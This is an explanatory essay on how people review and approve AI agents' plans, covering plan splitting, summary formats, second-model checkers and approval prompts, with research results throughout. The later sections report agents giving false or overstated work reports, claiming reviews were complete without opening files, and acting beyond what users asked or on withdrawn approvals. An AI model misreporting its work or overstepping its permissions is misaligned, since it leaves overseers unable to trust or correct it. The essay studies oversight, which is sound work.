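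Participants did significantly worse on questions about a single sub-process when the sub-processes were on separate pages. This conflicts with the theory, which suggests that these questions should benefit most from splitting because the reader can ignore everything else. Turetken and colleagues suggest that readers lost time and attention moving between pages, and may have needed the surrounding steps to understand the ones in question. Participants also found the whole diagram easier to understand than the separate pages.

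For plan review, this is a reason to mark the parts on the full plan, perhaps with colours or headings, instead of hiding the rest. Printing the plan may help too. People who read the first diagram on paper averaged 6.0 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for those who read it on a screen. The researchers noticed the paper readers following the diagram with their fingers.

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, looked more closely at questions that cross from one part to another. Their diagram was divided into six fragments and had 41 activities, about as many as there were decisions in the database plan. The 46 participants could open only one fragment at a time. They judged eight statements about how two activities were related, such as whether one could happen only after the other.

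| | Both activities in one fragment | Activities in two fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 74% |
| Time per statement | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Time spent finding the activities | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Time spent working out the relation | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |

Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Eye-tracking, which failed for two participants, measured how long people took to find the activities and to work out how they were related. Most of the extra time went on reasoning after people had found both activities, rather than on moving between fragments to find them.

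The experiment had no undivided version, so some of the difference may be because the relations between fragments were already more complicated. But every statement named the two activities to compare, whereas a reviewer of the database plan has to discover that decisions 7 and 38 belong together, and may do worse than 74 per cent on questions of this kind.

Explicit conditions also linked the fragments. For example, one fragment could start only once the container was in the state "lifted", which another fragment produced. People still made mistakes about a quarter of the time, so writing down the conditions is not enough if readers have to follow them from page to page. It makes more sense to collect them in one list and check them as a separate task.

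*Human and automatic modularizations of process models to enhance their comprehension* compared several criteria that software could use to decide where to split a process model into sub-processes. The most promising criteria were based on how closely the steps are connected, which is consistent with Simon's argument.

### Splitting code for review

Reviewing another programmer's code is closer to approving a plan, because the reviewer is looking for mistakes. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 people, most of them professional developers. Each reviewed one small change to a program and two larger ones, to which the researchers had added known defects.

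Reviewers did significantly better on the small change. Those with greater working memory capacity also tended to find more of the defects that can be seen only by comparing separate places in the code. Working memory capacity had almost no relation to finding other defects. The fault in the database plan is also spread across separate places, so a reviewer with limited working memory might check every line competently and still be less likely to find it.

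A small change may simply be an easier one, so this result does not show that cutting a large change into pieces would help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested that directly with 28 developers. Some reviewed code changes that mixed unrelated work, and others reviewed the same changes divided by purpose. Those who received the divided version reported fewer false problems, but they did not find more real defects or understand the reasons for the changes any better. Splitting may therefore reduce pointless objections without helping reviewers catch serious faults.

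The order of the pieces affects how people read them. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that review tools sort files alphabetically and leave reviewers to work out the connections. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of the reviews studied. Almost 40 per cent of moves between files were to the next one in the list.

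The 2019 experiment could not establish whether a better order makes reviews more efficient. But if reviewers tend to follow the order they receive, whoever divides a plan largely decides which steps they will compare while they still remember both clearly. An agent usually presents its plan in the order it will carry it out, which here puts 25 other decisions between the copying rule and the deletion.

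### Judging pieces without seeing the whole

In the late 2010s, the non-profit research organisation Ought studied a more extreme form of division, known as factored cognition. Each person sees only a small piece of a large problem, works on it briefly and passes on the result. If people could solve hard problems this way, they might also be able to supervise AI systems whose work was too large for anyone to check as a whole.

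In an experiment published in 2020, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the film review or the other steps. Participants exposed some of the false claims by spotting an implausible step. However, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

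Disagreement over single steps matters because small error rates add up. If a reviewer judges 40 decisions separately, has a 98 per cent chance of being right on each, and makes mistakes independently, the chance of getting all 40 right is about 45 per cent (0.98^40). To have a 95 per cent chance of getting them all right, the reviewer would have to judge each decision with about 99.9 per cent accuracy.

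In practice, mistakes often cluster. A shop owner who misunderstands the word "archive" may misjudge every step that mentions it. For the same average number of mistakes, clustering leaves more reviews with none, so the true chance of a perfect review could be higher than 45 per cent. Some mistakes will also be harmless, such as objecting to a sound step. The calculation is still a reason not to divide a plan more finely than necessary, because with 20 judgements of the same reliability, the chance of getting all of them right rises to 67 per cent.

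The larger problem is that a reviewer could give 40 correct answers and still miss the database plan's fault, which lies in how four defensible decisions combine. Confirming an agent's tasks one by one, as some products allow, has the same weakness.

### Cutting a plan where few dependencies cross

These results suggest keeping closely connected decisions together and checking the links between parts as a task of its own. A reviewer can do this in four steps:

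1. Draw the dependencies. Beside each decision, write which things it reads, changes or deletes, such as customer records or staff passwords. Draw a line between decisions that involve the same thing.
2. Cut the plan into parts where few lines cross, even if this means taking decisions out of their original order.
3. Turn every line that crosses a cut into a written condition. It should state what must be true, by when, and which later step relies on it.
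4. Judge each part on the assumption that its conditions hold. Then go through the list of conditions and check whether the rest of the plan makes each one true.

The easiest way to divide the database plan would be into five consecutive blocks of eight decisions, ignoring the dependencies. Of the plan's 780 pairs of decisions, 140 would then fall within a block and the other 640 would be split between blocks. Decision 7 would be in the first block, decision 18 in the third, and decisions 33 and 38 in the fifth. The person reviewing the fifth block would see that the old database is removed on day 7 and the invoice check happens on day 10, but not that some customers were never copied.

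Suppose instead that the reviewer groups the decisions by what they affect, and that eight of the 40 involve the customer records. The result might look like this:

| Part | Number of decisions | Pairs inside the part |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records (including decisions 7, 18, 33 and 38) | 8 | 28 |
| Staff accounts and passwords | 9 | 36 |
| The shop's website | 10 | 45 |
| Reports and mailings | 7 | 21 |
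| Contracts with the two providers | 6 | 15 |

These parts contain 145 pairs to compare, only slightly more than the consecutive blocks, but all four faulty decisions are now in the same part. A reviewer who follows each customer's record through that part's eight decisions will come to the copying rule, the end of the backups, the deletion and the invoice check one after another. A table of states for this part needs only a few rows.

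The reviewer only needs to notice that the invoice check reads customer records and that the deletion removes some of them. They don't have to know in advance that the check needs inactive customers. Grouping decisions by what they affect can therefore bring steps together before anyone has worked out exactly how they are connected.

Some parts of the plan will still depend on each other. For example, the website reads from the old database at first, and the agent deletes that database on day 7, so one condition is that the website reads only from the new database by then. Another is that the contract with the old provider lasts until at least day 7. For each condition, the reviewer should check whether one part of the plan makes it true and whether it covers everything the other part needs.

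Reviewers can also use the finished list as a checklist. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, a University of Zurich study led by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves found that checklists can make searching code for errors more efficient.

Conditions can help reviewers find a fault even when the plan is split in the wrong place. Suppose the administrator reviews everything up to day 7 and the accounts team reviews the rest, which separates the four decisions that together cause the fault. The accounts team writes down what the invoice check relies on: "on day 10, the shop has a name and address for everyone who owes it money". The administrator works out from decisions 7, 18 and 33 that only active customers' records will remain, compares this with the accounts team's sentence and finds that the condition fails. Neither the administrator nor the accounts team has to consider all four decisions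 at once.

This depends on the accounts team writing the sentence carefully. If the team wrote "The customer database is available on day 10", the sentence would be true of the new database, and the plan would pass.

Drawing the dependencies is also demanding. Martini, Pinggera and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of working memory and the "process of process modelling"*, asked experienced and inexperienced people to diagram a process from a description. In both groups, people who were better at combining separate items into a pattern produced better diagrams. The ability to remember letters while doing sums made no significant difference. A reviewer who struggles to see how a plan fits together may therefore also struggle to divide it, so it is sensible to have someone who knows the work check how the plan was divided.

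Some things, often including passwords and permissions, connect to almost every part of a plan. Simon had to make an exception for household consumption when describing the economy, because it similarly has strong links to most industries. Schreiber and colleagues mention that designers of process diagrams sometimes put such concerns, including security and privacy, in a separate module. The reviewer can do the same and check that part against each of the others.

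If the list of conditions keeps growing, the plan may not divide well anywhere. Making the parts smaller won't help, because if 40 decisions are split into 40 parts, every dependency between decisions becomes a condition. The reviewer can ask the agent for a plan with fewer dependencies. For example, the agent could copy every customer's data first, and delete the old database only after all the other work is finished and checked. The earlier steps would no longer depend on the deletion date, and the reviewer could judge the deletion separately at the end.

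## Writing a plan summary that exposes errors

Even a well-divided plan with 40 decisions takes a long time to read, so a busy owner may read only the summary. A summary saves time by grouping many decisions under a few names, but this hides how those decisions are related. The same thing happens when people mentally group several variables into one, which psychologists call conceptual chunking.

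Losing detail is sometimes harmless. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of a puzzle in which a yellow disk lies on top of a white one. A solver who wants to move the white disk can think of the yellow one as the disk in the way, because its colour makes no difference to that move. When the colour does matter, the solver can check it by looking at the pole.

The same paper proposes that people use the simplest mental picture that works, and build a more complex one only when the simple one proves inadequate. In a summary of the shop's database plan, "retire the old system" would seem adequate, so the owner would have no reason to ask which records disappear, or when. The summary's writer therefore has to decide which relations the owner must still be able to see.

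### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington compared several summary formats in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent produces a trace, a record of what it did and the reasons it gave, with screenshots of the pages it visited.

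In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and used the ordinary trace to check its work. The participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed this, but the agent had added only two. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

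The second study tested three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation format explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification format listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked the ones the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. For a question about museum membership, for example, the agent assumed that the family would not bring guests.

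Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Each format had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

| Format | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
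| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The requirements and assumptions did best, but the evidence for ranking the formats is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to find in some formats than in others. The researchers also decided during the study that "insufficient information" was an acceptable answer for some tasks. The times include thinking aloud, and the most successful format was also the slowest.

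For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant screenshot and highlighted text. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the agent had not found the information. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

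Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. This is a moderate gain, but with so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be zero. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent (from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48).

The published figures also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They made two more correct judgements with the new interface because they rejected two fewer right answers. The new interface therefore helped people decide faster but did not help them find more errors.

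The new interface also changed how confident participants felt. When they wrongly approved an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 4.8 with the new one. When they rightly approved an answer, it was about 5 with the ordinary interface and 4.7 with the new one. Participants using the ordinary interface thus tended to be less sure of their mistaken approvals than their correct ones, which might have prompted some to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface, although there were only 11 mistaken approvals in each condition.

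Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves instead of relying on either interface. This may have made the interfaces seem more alike than they would be in everyday use, when people have less patience.

The results apply only partly to approving a plan. These participants checked finished work, in which each requirement had either been met or not, and they could compare claims with screenshots. Before a run, there are no screenshots, and a tick beside a requirement can only be a prediction that it will be met. The researchers also point out that many assumptions arise at decision points nobody could have predicted during planning, so no list written beforehand will be complete.

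The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. Software that produced them could make further mistakes. Even the manual lists repeated errors in the trace, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded that the agent had met it.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants in the second study approved a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had taken a sensible approach. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Checking whether the process is reasonable is a fair test of the agent's approach, and it sometimes exposed a missing step, but it can't show whether the agent carried out a step correctly. For example, an agent may be right to look up a ticket price but look it up for the wrong day.

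A flowchart encourages this kind of check because each box is a conceptual chunk that names an action but shows little about its result. When the answer was wrong, participants did worst with flowcharts, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Evidence could be persuasive in the same way. Some participants approved wrong answers because they saw the kind of information they would have looked for and didn't check that it supported the answer. Others checked one part thoroughly, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In the third study, one participant approved answers partly because the requirements and assumptions made sense. Listing assumptions therefore won't help readers catch errors if they check only whether the list looks sensible.

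When participants saw only the requirements and assumptions, without the process, one found the context "very torn apart" and another did not know how to fit the separate facts into a decision. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with this format, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The order of the steps showed what an early mistake would affect later, and without it participants could not see which facts depended on which.

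A summary can avoid both problems by starting with what must be true and citing the decision number behind each statement. The owner of the database plan could read "only customers active in the past 24 months are copied (decision 7)" and find that decision in its place among the others.

### Asking reviewers to find the assumptions

Instead of listing assumptions, a summary can make the reviewer look for them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Participants saw an AI system's plan, usually of six steps, and the resulting draft. Three of the plans contained a seeded error, a fault that researchers plant to see whether reviewers find it. One plan had an incorrect step, one lacked a necessary step and one included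 irrelevant steps.

After giving a first opinion, some participants had to pick a step and work out what the AI system must have assumed. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked to continue. The assumptions group accepted flawed work significantly less often than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no question.

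Even this modest result is uncertain. The paper's appendix reports a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that model, accuracy is 33 per cent for the assumptions group and 52 per cent for the group without a question, which reverses the order in the main results. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent, but they can't both be right as printed.

The researchers' 12 interviews give a better idea of what the questions might do. Five people went to the draft first, and three treated the plan as an occasional reference. The questions made people open steps they had skipped and return to the source material. One participant, who had skimmed the draft and did not know where to start checking, realised that the AI system had assumed it had access to information nobody had given it.

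An owner could do something similar by writing down one or two assumptions before reading the agent's list, and may then notice if the agent has left one out. This would take only a few minutes, but the experiment does not show that it would catch more errors.

### Whether agents summarise their own work faithfully

The agent that wrote a plan is the obvious author for its summary because it has all the details and the reasons for its choices, but it may also have learned to write what reviewers approve. Most of the recent evidence about how reliably agents summarize comes from reports on finished work.

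Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports. They also examined 339 claims from cases in which an agent had admitted the problem after a user challenged it. The agent had overstated its success in 69 per cent of these claims.

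In one case, a user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the program and saw the same errors. The agent's code had been discarding every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, so someone who checked only for the edit would have believed the report.

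Summaries can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53 per cent of those runs, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

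An agent's admissions may deserve more trust than its assurances. In *AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If this holds for plans, an owner should take "I have not checked whether the backups are needed" seriously, and ask for the evidence behind "all data is safe".

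A plan summary can exaggerate what the plan will do or include a permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied notes that agents write to themselves when their record of a task becomes too long. Two AI readers confirmed a false statement of permission in 0.1 per cent of one small model's notes and 1.3 per cent of another's. In one task, a person approved renaming something and then withdrew the approval. The agent's notes still listed the approval, and the next agent carried out the renaming in two of four reruns. It did so in no reruns after Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with filler.

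These errors were rare, and the notes were written for another agent, not a person. Still, a line such as "the shop has agreed to delete inactive customers" could lead an owner to stop reviewing decision 7, especially if the owner assumes a colleague agreed. The summary should list who gave each permission and when.

An agent's instructions can make some of these errors less common. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' instructions with one explaining where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of notes containing an invented restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent.

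A plan's summary is easier to check than a work report because the plan itself is the complete record. A reviewer can look for the decision that supports each sentence of the summary. This exposes false statements but not omissions. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the plan's decisions and check which ones the summary leaves out.

### Using a second model to check the summary

A second model that didn't write the plan can do both kinds of comparison. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80 per cent when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Much of the gain seems to have come from telling the checker which kinds of false claims to look for, so asking a model to check every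 deletion, permission and date may work better than asking it to "review this plan".

That score measures the checker alone. It is less certain whether a person decides better with the checker's help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier studies which found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented flaws.

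In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from an older version of GPT-4 and told them the model was usually but not always right. Simple forms of help from the same model did not improve people's performance overall, but reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

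The kind of help reviewers get seems to matter. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites older studies in which explanations and confidence scores often failed to help people judge when to rely on a model, particularly when the model was confidently wrong.

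In one study, an assistant that gave both verdicts and evidence helped people review court documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check whether debt collection cases met seven legal requirements. The files averaged about 55 pages. The design partly resembles a plan review, because the students had to check a fixed list of conditions against scattered documents.

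Students who saw a model's finding on each part of a requirement, with quotations from the case files, were about 94 per cent accurate, 5.3 percentage points higher than students who worked alone. They also spent 26 per cent less time on each requirement. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some where students working alone had judged correctly.

The assistant saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. In the database plan, a second model could gather every decision that affects the customer records and quote the relevant line from each. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. AI-written summaries alone made the students neither faster nor better, but highlighting the original documents cut the time by 30 per cent without a measurable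 loss of quality.

These results favour a checker that points to decisions in the plan over one that only approves it. The second model should preferably receive the plan before the agent's summary, so that it might catch what the summary leaves out. It may still miss the same problems as the agent. For example, if both models treat an ordinary database move as copying everything, neither may flag decision 7.

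### What fixed software can add

Some parts of a summary don't need a language model. A program with fixed rules could list every step that deletes, overwrites or lets something expire, with its date. It would list a deletion even if the agent had described it as unimportant. In the study of court documents, rule-based software searched the original files for each quotation and discarded any it could not find.

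Fixed rules are much less reliable at interpreting ordinary sentences. Chu used a rule-based program to flag notes that might contain false permissions, but the AI readers confirmed only 39 of its 289 flags. Most of the others correctly stated that an action needed no approval or that a request was still waiting for an answer. A program would therefore work better if the agent wrote its plan in a standard form, with separate fields for the action, the data it affects and the date.

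Even then, the program could use only what the fields contain. It could report that the old database is deleted on day 7, but not that a customer from three years ago might still owe money. It makes sense for software to list the deletions and dates, the agent to state its assumptions, and a second model to check both against the plan. The owner can then concentrate on whether the assumptions are true of the shop.

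Researchers once had to summarise long texts in layers. In 2021, OpenAI described a model that summarised short passages of a book, then summarised those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. People could check a single step without reading everything, but if the first layer left out a fact, no later layer could restore it. Current models can read a plan of 40 decisions in one go, so there is little reason to take that risk. However, an agent with room for the whole text may still not read it all, as when Smyth and colleagues' agents skipped files that would all have fitted.

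### Two summaries of the database plan

The most natural way to summarise the shop's plan is by phase:

1. Copying (day 0): copy customer records to the new provider.
2. Switching (days 1 to 4): move the website, staff accounts and mailings to the new system.
3. Cleaning up (days 5 to 7): let the old backups expire and retire the old database.
4. Final checks (day 10): check unpaid invoices.

Every line is true, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong. The steps are also a reasonable way to move a database, and in the Magentic-UI studies people approved wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable.

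The second summary covers the same plan but starts with what could go wrong.

Assumptions:

- Nobody will need the records of customers who have been inactive for more than 24 months (decision 7). The shop has not confirmed this.
- The copying will finish before day 7. The agent will delete the old database on that date either way (decision 33).

Irreversible actions, whose effects the shop cannot undo at an acceptable cost:

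- On day 5, the last backups of the old database expire (decision 18).
- On day 7, the agent deletes the old database (decision 33). This destroys the only remaining records of inactive customers.

What the shop can recover:

| If the shop finds that an inactive customer's record is missing on | It can restore the record from |
|---|---|
| Days 0 to 4 | The old database or its backups |
| Days 5 and 6 | The old database |
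| Days 7 to 9 | Nowhere |
| Day 10, when the invoice check needs the record (decision 38) | Nowhere |

The phrase "customer records" in the phase summary hides the rule about inactive customers. It could mean all of the records or only some, and most people would assume all. The second summary identifies the customers who are left out and presents the rule as an assumption, which the owner can confirm or correct. An owner who knows that old customers still owe money can object without reading further.

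"Cleaning up" describes two separate losses as one chore. An owner who reads it learns that old things will disappear, but not that the first loss removes the protection against the second. The list of irreversible actions shows the two dates separately, along with what the deletion destroys. An owner might reasonably approve deleting an old database but would probably think harder about destroying the only copy of something.

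The phase summary lists the invoice check under "final checks", so the check also looks like a safeguard. The recovery table shows it beside what the shop can still restore that day, so the owner can see that the check comes too late. The recovery table is a shortened table of states, with one column for the question the owner cares about.

The phase summary omits one of the four facts the owner would have to combine to find the fault. With the second summary, the owner only has to understand that the invoice check needs records that no longer exist. That summary already combines the other decisions and gives their numbers so the owner can check whether they were combined correctly.

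The words "the shop has not confirmed this" also matter. A green tick beside "customer data is safe" would be shorter, but it would suggest that someone had checked. If the agent doesn't know whether the shop needs the old records, the agent should say so in the summary.

The second format is longer and leaves out most of the ordinary work, so the owner may still want the four phases as an introduction. It could also become unreadable if the agent listed everything it assumed, including that the new provider will stay in business. A practical rule is to start with the assumptions that, if wrong, would cause damage the shop could not repair, and to put the rest further down.

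Nobody has tested these two summaries on reviewers. The Magentic-UI results are a reason for caution, because a clear list raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. The second format would be especially dangerous if the agent got the recovery table wrong. An owner who read "the old database" beside day 10 would probably be reassured by such a precise answer and stop looking. It makes sense to check at least that table against the plan, starting with the latest date the shop might discover a problem.

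The summary's designer can also test whether it leaves out something important. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) does this for reports on programming work by comparing the instructions a reader gives after seeing only the report with those given after missing facts are restored. For the database plan, an owner could make a decision from the phase summary, then read one more sentence: "From day 7, no copy of inactive customers' records will exist." If the owner now wants to change the plan, that sentence belongs in the summary.

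## Deciding when to ask for approval

Even a good summary helps only if a reviewer reads it while the plan can still be changed. An agent can ask a person to approve the whole plan before it starts, each action as it comes up, only irreversible actions, or the finished result. Some products combine these. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the code it wants to add, and other designs group related actions into one request.

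The choice determines what the owner of the database plan would see, and when.

| Approval of | What the owner sees | Can the shop still avoid the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | All 40 decisions before any takes effect | Yes |
| Each action | A long series of requests, including one to delete an old database on day 7 | Yes, but no single request suggests a problem |
| Irreversible actions only | The request to delete the old database on day 7 | Yes, but the backups are already gone |
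| The result | Debts with no customer attached on day 10 | No |

The third row doesn't list the backups' expiry because the agent does nothing on day 5. It set how long the backups would last earlier, and they expire automatically. Software that asks for permission before each dangerous action would therefore not ask on day 5.

### What developers approve in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, reports a 93 per cent approval rate for prompts and attributes it to approval fatigue. About half of active command-line users have also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

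We can't conclude from the two percentages that people review plans carefully and approve actions with little scrutiny. Most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a developer who studied every prompt might also approve 97 per cent of them. A developer may also reject a plan without having found a fault, because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement.

A plan also contains many decisions, and one objection is enough to reject it. Suppose a developer objects to 3 per cent of individual decisions, the same rate as for permission prompts, and that the objections are independent. The chance of rejecting a plan with 16 decisions is 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39 per cent. This could explain the whole difference in rejection rates, even if people examined each decision in a plan no more closely than they examine a prompt.

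### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger when asked to approve single commands. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in an environment set up for the test. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring.

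The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers blocked so few, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but it wouldn't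 be enough on its own.

Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so if either could stop a command, using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Human review seems almost worthless in that arrangement. If auto mode instead only raised an alarm and the tester had the final say, the testers might have approved many of the 800 commands that only auto mode would have stopped.

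The figure also rests on the assumption that people would pay the same attention in both arrangements. These testers saw the dangerous command among a stream of ordinary ones. Someone who saw only a few requests a day might look harder at each, or might relax because a machine had already checked them. The study tested neither possibility. It shows that adding a tired reviewer to an automated check gains very little, but it is much weaker evidence about a person who answers a few well-chosen questions.

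The testers had no stake in the code, whereas people working on their own projects have more to lose and are more likely to recognise the name of an important database. Anthropic was also reporting on a feature of its own product. It found a smaller difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, where 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the tasks may have differed, and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers and staff depend on.

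In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly stopped only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model usually identified the danger in the cases it let through, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

An approved plan could make this mistake more likely. An owner who has approved all 40 decisions in the database plan has agreed to the deletion on day 7, so a check for the owner's permission will probably find it. Such a check is useful for stopping an agent that departs from its plan, but it does little to catch faults in the plan itself.

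### Rules that decide which actions need approval

People can also decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with other arrangements among 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group reviewed every action. Another saw only the ten a model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. A third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

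People who were asked to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested actions, and those with the automated filter blocked 54 per cent. The model had flagged all of these actions, so a person had approved each one that went ahead in the filter group. People who wrote rules did worst, blocking about 20 percentage points less than those who were asked about every action. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked.

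Some of those approvals were reasonable. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and few people would object to such a call. But 17 of 29 also agreed to permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because only rule-writers who had chosen "ask" saw these requests, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers separately. Still, it gives little reason to think that people will be careful about a deletion just because they are asked about few things.

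### What the request should show

An approval request that shows only the next action can look harmless when the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the individual invoice rows.

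The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| The request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
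| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two groups saw the same facts, and the difference between them could plausibly be zero after statistical adjustment. When the fault depended on a chain of steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions, so one sentence about the consequence may not be enough for a fault like the one in the database plan.

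People also approved slightly fewer permitted actions as they saw more, and took about twice as long. An extra 20 seconds is reasonable for a deletion, but it adds up over hundreds of file edits. This is a good reason to ask for approval rarely and show a lot when asking.

### Involving people in the plan and in the run

Reviewers who can edit a plan can also make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and exchanging money. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, correct each action during the run, do both or do neither. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed.

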